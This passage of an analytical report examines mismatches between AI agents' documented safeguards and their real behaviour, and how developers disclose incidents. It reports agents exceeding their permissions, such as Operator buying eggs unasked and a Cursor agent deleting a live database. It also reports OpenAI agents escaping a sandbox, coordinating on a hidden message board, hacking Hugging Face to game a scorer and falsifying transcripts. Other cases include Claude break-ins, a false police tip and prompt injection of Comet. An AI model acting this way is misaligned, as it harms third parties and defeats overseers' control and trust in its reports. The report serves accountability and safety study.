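Polley's statement and Brave's findings can both be true, because Perplexity may have blocked the particular attacks that Trail of Bits demonstrated without removing the underlying weakness. But a customer who read that the company had closed the gaps would probably have expected more. The evidence against Comet is strong even though Brave sells a competing browser, because a firm working for Perplexity had demonstrated the same kind of attack three months earlier.

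According to PPC Land, Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" in later reports of an attack that used a malicious link, and marked them "not applicable". Brave found another weakness in October, in the way Comet handled screenshots. By December, Comet had several layers of defence, according to the security firm Evoke Security (2025). One asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, which can limit the damage from a hijacked agent but doesn't prevent the hijacking.

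### Perplexity's declared crawlers

Perplexity also runs an answer engine, which reads websites to answer users' questions. It publishes the names of the two crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) it uses for this, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, so website owners can recognise and block them. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025), Cloudflare accused the company of using other crawlers it had not declared.

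Customers complained to Cloudflare that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. Cloudflare set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed. Each had a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may read, and the file prohibited them from reading anything. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, it still gave details of their content.

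According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, Perplexity switched to an undeclared one that looked like a Chrome browser and used IP addresses outside its published range. Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling both when the site's robots.txt file disallowed crawling and when Cloudflare blocked it.

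Perplexity denied the accusation. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) attributes the 3 to 6 million requests to other customers of BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity says it uses for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity accounted for at most 1.5% of that traffic. The company also complains that Cloudflare hid its methods. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity accused of scraping websites even when told not to* reports that a spokesperson had earlier called Cloudflare's post a sales pitch and told TechCrunch that the bot "isn't even ours".

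Mistaking BrowserBase's requests for Perplexity's could explain Cloudflare's traffic estimate, but not how Perplexity answered questions about Cloudflare's secret test sites. The spokesperson responded that Cloudflare's screenshots "show that no content was accessed", which contradicts Cloudflare's description of them. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and has not published enough for an outsider to repeat its traffic analysis. The test sites are therefore better evidence than the traffic estimate, but the case remains disputed.

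Perplexity also argues that a program fetching a page for a particular user is not a crawler and need not be treated like one. It points out that Google's tools for fetching pages at a user's request follow that request even when robots.txt disallows it. This argument may justify ignoring robots.txt, but it does not justify disguising a program after a website has blocked it.

Amazon made a similar allegation about Comet in a lawsuit, claiming that the browser's assistant shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A district court ordered a temporary stop in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the order in August. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the law, explains that the court considered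 the user, rather than Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon's site. That reasoning does not settle whether the assistant hid that it was an AI agent.

### Operator's unapproved eggs

OpenAI's Operator was an early browser agent, available in February 2025 as a preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. OpenAI said Operator was supposed to require the user's confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase.

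Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he logged in to grocery services for the agent, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. He said it could add eggs to a basket to check the final price, but he did not ask it to buy any. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and tips, delivery and other fees brought the total to $31.43. It also reported the wrong total, $19.68.

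OpenAI admitted that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that Fowler's case was not the only one. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which "the model should default to asking for user input". This wording suggests that the model decided when to ask, rather than the software blocking every payment until the user approved it.

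### A coding agent and a deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was part of Cursor, a popular programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the event in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can block commands and tool calls capable of damaging a live system. Cursor also markets its Plan Mode as keeping an agent read-only until the user approves the agent's plan. Crane had added his own safety rules to the project, but he doesn't say whether Plan Mode was on.

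The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential did not work. It looked for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted his database, and did not know it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

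The agent later produced what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its behaviour. Fortune (2025) reports that after Replit's coding agent wiped a database in July 2025, the user said the agent's account of the deletion was wrong and he should have challenged it. One of the rules in the PocketOS "confession" also covers only destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so read strictly it would not cover deleting a storage volume at Railway.

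Railway confirms, in an account by Abdelwahab, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway accepted the request as it would any other with a valid token. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and recovered PocketOS's data.

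Railway's documentation did accurately warn that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane considers it misleading to call such copies backups. He blames the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

Crane also cites an earlier failure of Plan Mode. In December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" after an agent deleted files and shut down running programs even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Crane has contacted lawyers about his own case, so his selection of past incidents may not be balanced.

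### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Safeguard | Why it failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, hijacking | Layered protections | Present but weak | OpenAI's own account of CAISI's test |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological misuse | Moderation of harmful content | Misconfigured | OpenAI's own account of AISI's test |
| Comet | Separation of web pages from the user's instructions | Absent in July 2025, and weak after the first fix | Demonstration by a rival, and Perplexity's fixes |
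| Perplexity's crawlers | Declared identities | Disputed | Cloudflare's tests, which Perplexity rejects |
| Operator | Confirmation before purchases | Probably an instruction the model could ignore | A journalist's purchase, and OpenAI's admission |
| Cursor at PocketOS | Rules against destructive actions | Instructions the model could ignore | The customer's account |
| Railway at PocketOS | Time to undo a deletion | Absent for requests from software | Railway's own account |
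| Cursor's Plan Mode | Read-only until approval | Present but weak | A Cursor employee's statement, as Crane quotes it |

Some of these classifications are uncertain because outsiders rarely see how a vendor built a safeguard. Perplexity's crawlers fit none of the four causes well. If Cloudflare is right, Perplexity deliberately did something its published list did not disclose, and no safeguard failed.

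A single accident can also have several causes. The PocketOS database would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask, if the token had worked only for web addresses, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. Better instructions to the model would have addressed only the first. Crane wants vendors to build safeguards into tokens and the systems that receive an agent's requests, because those protections would have worked however the model behaved.

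The cause of a failure also affects how far customers can rely on the vendor's fix. Railway's delay applies to every deletion, and a customer can check it by deleting an empty volume. OpenAI's promise to make Operator ask for confirmation more reliably is harder to check, because Operator may ask 99 times and then fail to ask the next time. Perplexity's first fix for Comet shows that a patch can stop one version of an attack but not others.

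### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

The well-documented cases prove that mismatches occurred, but they can't show how often agents depart from their documentation, because a search for mismatches leaves out the agents that behaved as documented. Cloudflare's test of ChatGPT is a rare published example of a product doing what its developer said it would. Cloudflare published the result only because it wanted a comparison with Perplexity.

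News reports are not enough to work out an agent's failure rate, because they miss some failures and usually don't say how many times the agent could have failed. Suppose Porter, the invented purchasing agent, makes 10,000 purchases a month and skips approval for 5% of them, or 500. A more popular rival makes a million purchases a month and skips approval for 0.1%, or 1,000. If the press reports one failure in 500, there will be one story about Porter and two about the rival, even though Porter's failure rate is fifty times as high.

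Some failures are much easier to notice than others. Fowler received an alert from his credit card app, and after the PocketOS deletion, rental firms had no record of customers who came to collect their cars. Someone whose agent leaks an email may never find out. Investigators also choose which products to examine. Brave examined Comet while building a similar feature, and Cloudflare acted on complaints from its customers.

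Mismatches are easier to find when a vendor makes specific promises, as OpenAI did about Operator's purchases, than when it makes vague ones. A count of mismatches could therefore make a vendor with detailed documentation look worse than one that promises almost nothing.

Collecting more reports doesn't solve these problems, since many may describe the same event or rely on the same witness. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* bases its record of Operator's purchase on Fowler's article. News coverage of PocketOS drew heavily on Crane's posts, and the OECD compiled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) from news reports. That entry, dated three days after the deletion, lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data.

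A researcher could estimate how often documentation is wrong by testing a random sample of claims from many vendors' documents, including claims that nobody suspects. Estimating how often a particular safeguard fails in use would require the vendor's records. Of these vendors, OpenAI came closest to giving such a rate when it wrote "occasionally", and it could probably have given a number from Operator's logs instead.

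## How complete are developers' reports of their own incidents?

Operator and Comet were already available to users when they failed, but during 2026 agents that developers were still testing also caused harm, in some cases by breaking into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. The developer holds most of the records of a test, so the public depends on it to notice an incident, tell the people affected and explain what happened. Victims have records too, and journalists or invited investigators sometimes examine the same event, so readers can compare the developer's account with theirs.

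### How OpenAI learned of its own attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI published a detailed timeline of the incident in an August technical report. It had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products and was relying on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out of the sandbox on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

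OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, after the agents' activity inside its own systems set off an internal alarm. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

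OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alarm on 19 July, but many readers would have concluded that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face on its own.

The August report is more candid. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store. It took the store offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out.

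Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". Still, outsiders would have struggled to discover the decision of 27 June, so OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, although it did so five weeks after its first account.

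### Two reports on the same attack

On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

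| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence | Its own systems, alarms and staff, and its contacts with victims | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
| Subject | The attack, OpenAI's response and its plans | Seven agreed questions, mainly about what the agents did and why |
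| Limits | OpenAI was investigating itself | No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and no chance to question the research model |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the scope and terms of the work |

The two reports agree on the main events. The research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an improvised message board. They were also given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, which pushed them towards cheating.

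The outsiders established that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's account of why its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had written in July that the models did it to obtain the test's solutions. The investigators found that the models could already produce the answers they needed to submit, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

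This makes the incident more worrying, because developers rely on an agent's records to find out what it did. Agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those reviewed. The falsifications the team found were obvious, small-scale experiments meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The team could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

Only OpenAI reported on the missed alarms, the other companies affected and its own response. Those subjects were outside the scope of the investigators' work, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The events that reflect most directly on OpenAI's management therefore received the least independent scrutiny.

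The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence because OpenAI supplied the data for both. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators found this selection too limited, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a broader search for agents using the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

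Another weakness is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of the material, because there was far too much for them to read. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe some of what the instructions said. They told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Neither team explains how training produced agents that ignored these instructions. METR had earlier proposed that investigators look for such root causes and judge whether a developer's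 planned fixes address them. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### "No internet access"

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, which Anthropic does not name.

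In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, and says neither company knew about the connection.

The statement "no internet access" in a prompt is true only if someone has configured the machine that way, so somebody has to check it. A member of staff can do a basic check in seconds by trying to open an outside website from the machine before the test starts. Two companies were involved, and each may have assumed that the other had done this. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

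The false statement also did harm because it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. An unchecked claim can also mislead a customer. If the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, wrongly says that Porter's sandbox blocks unknown websites, a customer may trust Porter with data it would otherwise withhold.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

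By September Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. A deeper analysis found that the models had explained away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. When researchers re-ran the newest model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the earlier decision to stop may have been luck. The later account also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at one organisation, which the July account does not mention.

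Anthropic had also missed an incident. In August, gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR led it to a set of test runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported as a new disclosure.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked. It found no others that Anthropic judged to be as severe.

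### Incidents that took months to surface

Less severe cases continued to appear. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a public website to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model had been told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not mention forms. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in the week of 9 October, when it published its report. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

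The same report covers several other kinds of behaviour. Mint describes an unreleased model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form. On several occasions, the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, and the model submitted the real form on the government's website instead. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", but the police department that received the false tip appears to have considered it more serious than that.

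Some OpenAI incidents took just as long to emerge. One of its agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, but the government didn't hear about it until 10 September. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, and that Australia began a forensic investigation. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company rated two as "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

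In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but did not disclose it before Reuters revealed it in early September. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after outsiders had made it public.

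A victim may detect an attack without being able to tell whose model is behind it. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's website as part of a test by the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI noticed them, but according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch AI could not independently confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

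| Incident (2026) | When it happened | Who found it | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one break-in | January | Anthropic, in August | Date not given | September |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Spring | OpenAI knew; Reuters reported it | Not reported | Early September, from Reuters |
| Claude, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 27 July for two of the three | 30 July |
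| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Not reported | 10 September | By 30 September |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude, Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | Week of 9 October | 9 October |
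| Gemini agents, Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI | Epoch AI noticed the agents itself | By 16 November |

Most of the delay in disclosing Claude's break-ins at three organisations came before Anthropic knew about them. The earliest attack went unnoticed for about three months, but Anthropic began notifying the victims three days after it had identified all three incidents and told the public three days after that. The false tip also went unnoticed for more than two months. Better monitoring would have shortened these delays far more than a stricter disclosure deadline. In the case of the German wiki, by contrast, OpenAI already knew what its agents had done and decided not to publish it.

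### The developers' defence and the critics' answer

Developers can point out that some of these incidents might never have come to light without their reports. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed that Claude had broken in. Anthropic searched old records, found attacks that nobody had complained about and published them. It later published corrections that made its models look worse. OpenAI disclosed alarms that its staff had failed to act on, and let outsiders read agents' unedited reasoning.

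Both companies also say that the tests ran without the safeguards in their products, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack someone. The missing safeguards do not excuse weak containment, because containment matters more when other safeguards are off.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is also a reasonable explanation for its mistaken first account. People who demand prompt disclosure have to accept some wrong early explanations. But both companies' first accounts erred in the companies' favour. OpenAI's gave the impression that it had caught the attack, and Anthropic's put most of the blame on the test set-up. A first report therefore deserves more trust on dates and events than on the cause.

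Critics complain mainly about delay. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic's search was voluntary, but it began only after OpenAI's disclosure, which followed Hugging Face's announcement. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack and announced it, the public might have waited much longer for all of these reports.

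Another problem is that outsiders cannot ask an unnamed victim whether the developer's account is correct. Hugging Face, whose name was public from the start, published its own analysis, with code and evidence from its systems that OpenAI's report lacks. Anthropic says that some of the organisations in its October report asked to remain anonymous, and a company with an unrepaired weakness has good reason to do so. In such cases, the developer could give the name to a regulator or an outside investigator.

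Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain unpublished. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that there were 80 known incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions and that most of these episodes had not been public. These claims are unproven, but both companies disclosed further incidents after their first reports, so the public list is probably incomplete.

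### Rules for reporting incidents

In early September, after the reports about the German wiki, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI released its rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, whether or not it breaches anyone's security.

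OpenAI staff can flag a possible case to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate it further. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI intends to publish cases even if it has not finished investigating or fixing them. It has promised to lean towards disclosure when unsure how significant a case is.

The first six reports did not meet that standard of speed. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI had known about the cases for between 38 and 114 days before publishing them. One of the events happened in October 2025. OpenAI says the six do not cover all the cases it knows about or the full range of severity. Its leaders still choose what to publish, though it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

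On 9 October, the day of Anthropic's report on the false police tip, US officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models and deal with the causes. The Business Times mentions no deadline or penalty. A company could also notify the victims without telling the public. And because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, Anthropic could not have told the Philadelphia police about the false tip until late September, even under this rule.

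A published commitment does not ensure that a company notices incidents, either. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework that explained how its practices matched California's law on advanced AI and a European code of practice. Around that time, its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and the attack on Hugging Face followed six weeks later.

Anthropic has made changes that could help it notice incidents sooner. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its advanced agents. It has also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

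A disclosure on 18 November suggests that OpenAI can now publish some cases faster. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI published the case while still uncertain of the cause, as it promises to do in its framework. But this was an easy case to disclose, because nothing was stolen and no outside organisation was involved.

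Developers could make delays much easier to judge by giving five dates for every incident: when it happened, when the first warning came, when staff understood what had happened, when they told the people affected and when they told the public. OpenAI's August report gives all five for Hugging Face, so readers can see that the company had its first warnings weeks before the attack and told Hugging Face the same day its staff understood what had happened.

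## How long does published safety information stay true?

A system card describes the configuration that the developer tested before release. Customers may use the agent for months while the developer keeps changing it. A change that the developer doesn't announce, or doesn't reflect in its safety documents, is a silent update. Silent updates can make a card that was accurate at release misleading within months.

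### What can change after release

Suppose the vendor of Porter, the invented purchasing agent, publishes a test in which Porter asked for approval in 98% of purchases. The vendor could change any part of Porter the next day.

| What changes | Example | Could a customer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Porter moves to a newer model | Yes, if the product shows the version |
| Routing between models | Some requests go to a cheaper or more restricted model | Only if the product or its logs name the model that answered |
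| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | The vendor deletes a line about checking prices | Rarely, because customers usually can't see the prompt |
| Tools and permissions | Porter can now read the customer's email | Usually, if Porter has to request the new access |
| Filters | A looser filter lets more supplier messages through | Only by sending something the old filter blocked |
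| Default settings | Porter asks for approval only above $100 | Yes, if the customer checks the settings |
| A supplier's model | The company behind Porter's model alters or withdraws it | Only if the supplier or the vendor says so |

Customers are most likely to notice changes that get in their way. They would complain if Porter started asking for approval twice, but if it stopped asking about small invoices, many would not notice until a wrong payment went through.

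### Faults that the developer missed

Sometimes the developer doesn't know that its product has changed. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run its models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users far more than the average suggests. The other two faults began in late August and made models produce the wrong text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.

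In an earlier notice on its status page, recorded on 9 September in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), Anthropic said that the longest-running fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The full account, published eight days later, disclosed that about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message routed to the wrong type of server, which few readers of the earlier notice would have guessed.

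Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

The following spring, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes to its coding agent in 2026:

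- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It explained this inside the product, and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
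- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one measure. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic's tests again did not reproduce the problems at first. The models had not changed, so their system cards could still describe them accurately even though customers were using a noticeably different agent.

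Both accounts concern the quality of Claude's work rather than its safety, but similar faults could affect safety. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may also lose its reason for leaving a file alone. A safety fault could last longer than these did, because users complain quickly when code gets worse, but few would notice if an agent's resistance to malicious instructions fell from 99% to 97%.

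### Requests that go to another model

A developer may also send some requests to a different model on purpose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, says that automated monitors look for signs of hacking in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and send risky ones to GPT-5.2, which is worse at hacking. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line program told users about the switch, though the company promised to add notices elsewhere within days.

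On 12 February 2026, a week after the model's release, a paying user complained about the switch on the forum Hacker News, in a post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The user had noticed slower and different answers, turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2's name in them. Nobody has verified the post, but it fits the practice OpenAI had disclosed. Despite that disclosure, the user had to check the logs to learn that the switch was happening. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a message that warns of extra safety checks and offers a retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

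Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that the restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models.

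Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for determined attackers to learn which requests to disguise, but it also harms honest users. Ready (2026) points out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a programmer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Outside researchers might also have unknowingly tested a weakened model and published the result as Fable 5's. Anthropic dropped the hidden restriction a day after the release and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that requests that triggered it would instead go openly to Claude Opus 4.8.

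Published safety results can stop applying when a conversation switches to another model, even if the user is told. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and the conversation then stays on an Opus model unless the user switches back. The filters that trigger the switch check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a stranger's web page could determine which model finishes an agent's task. Requests about hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding test, prompt injection succeeded about five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, so Fable 5's lower rate no longer applies after a switch to Opus 4.8.

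Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models have to arrange the switch to a fallback model themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if they don't, a blocked request returns a normal response labeled "refusal" rather than an error. Software that checks only for errors could miss it. Testers can guard against confusion by recording which model gave each answer. Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI, does this automatically.

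### Filters and suppliers' models

Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a rewritten filter that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but does not say how many get through. Any test of the old filter is now out of date. The update reached Anthropic's own products before those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a time customers could buy "Fable 5" with either filter.

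A vendor that builds on another company's model can also receive a new version without changing its own software. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, which developers access as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), OpenAI described a more measured tone and clearer answers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the update "not a huge change". A vendor would need to run its own tests to learn whether the update had affected its agent's safety.

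Advance notice helps, though plans can change. On 1 May 2026, GitHub announced that it would withdraw GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex from its coding assistant Copilot on 1 June, except for GPT-5.2-Codex in code review (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex*, 2026). It withdrew them on 5 June instead, and the model it kept in code review was GPT-5.2 (*GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated*, 2026). GitHub suggested GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5.2, but newer models are not always safer. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4-thinking on one of OpenAI's own prompt injection tests.

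### How outsiders detect a change

An outsider can give an agent the same tasks at two different times and compare the results. Suppose Porter refuses 95 of 100 malicious requests in March and 85 of 100 in June. The overall refusal rate is 90%, and the standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.95 − 0.85) / √(0.9 × 0.1 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.4.

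If Porter had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. It is unclear from this result whether the vendor changed the model, the prompt or a filter.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A customer who made a fresh comparison of this kind every week for a year would have about a 60% chance of seeing at least one gap that large, even if Porter never changed. After an alarm, the customer should repeat the test before accusing the vendor. Small changes are also hard to detect. If the refusal rate fell from 95% to 93%, the customer would need about 1,100 runs in each round for the gap to reach a z of 2.

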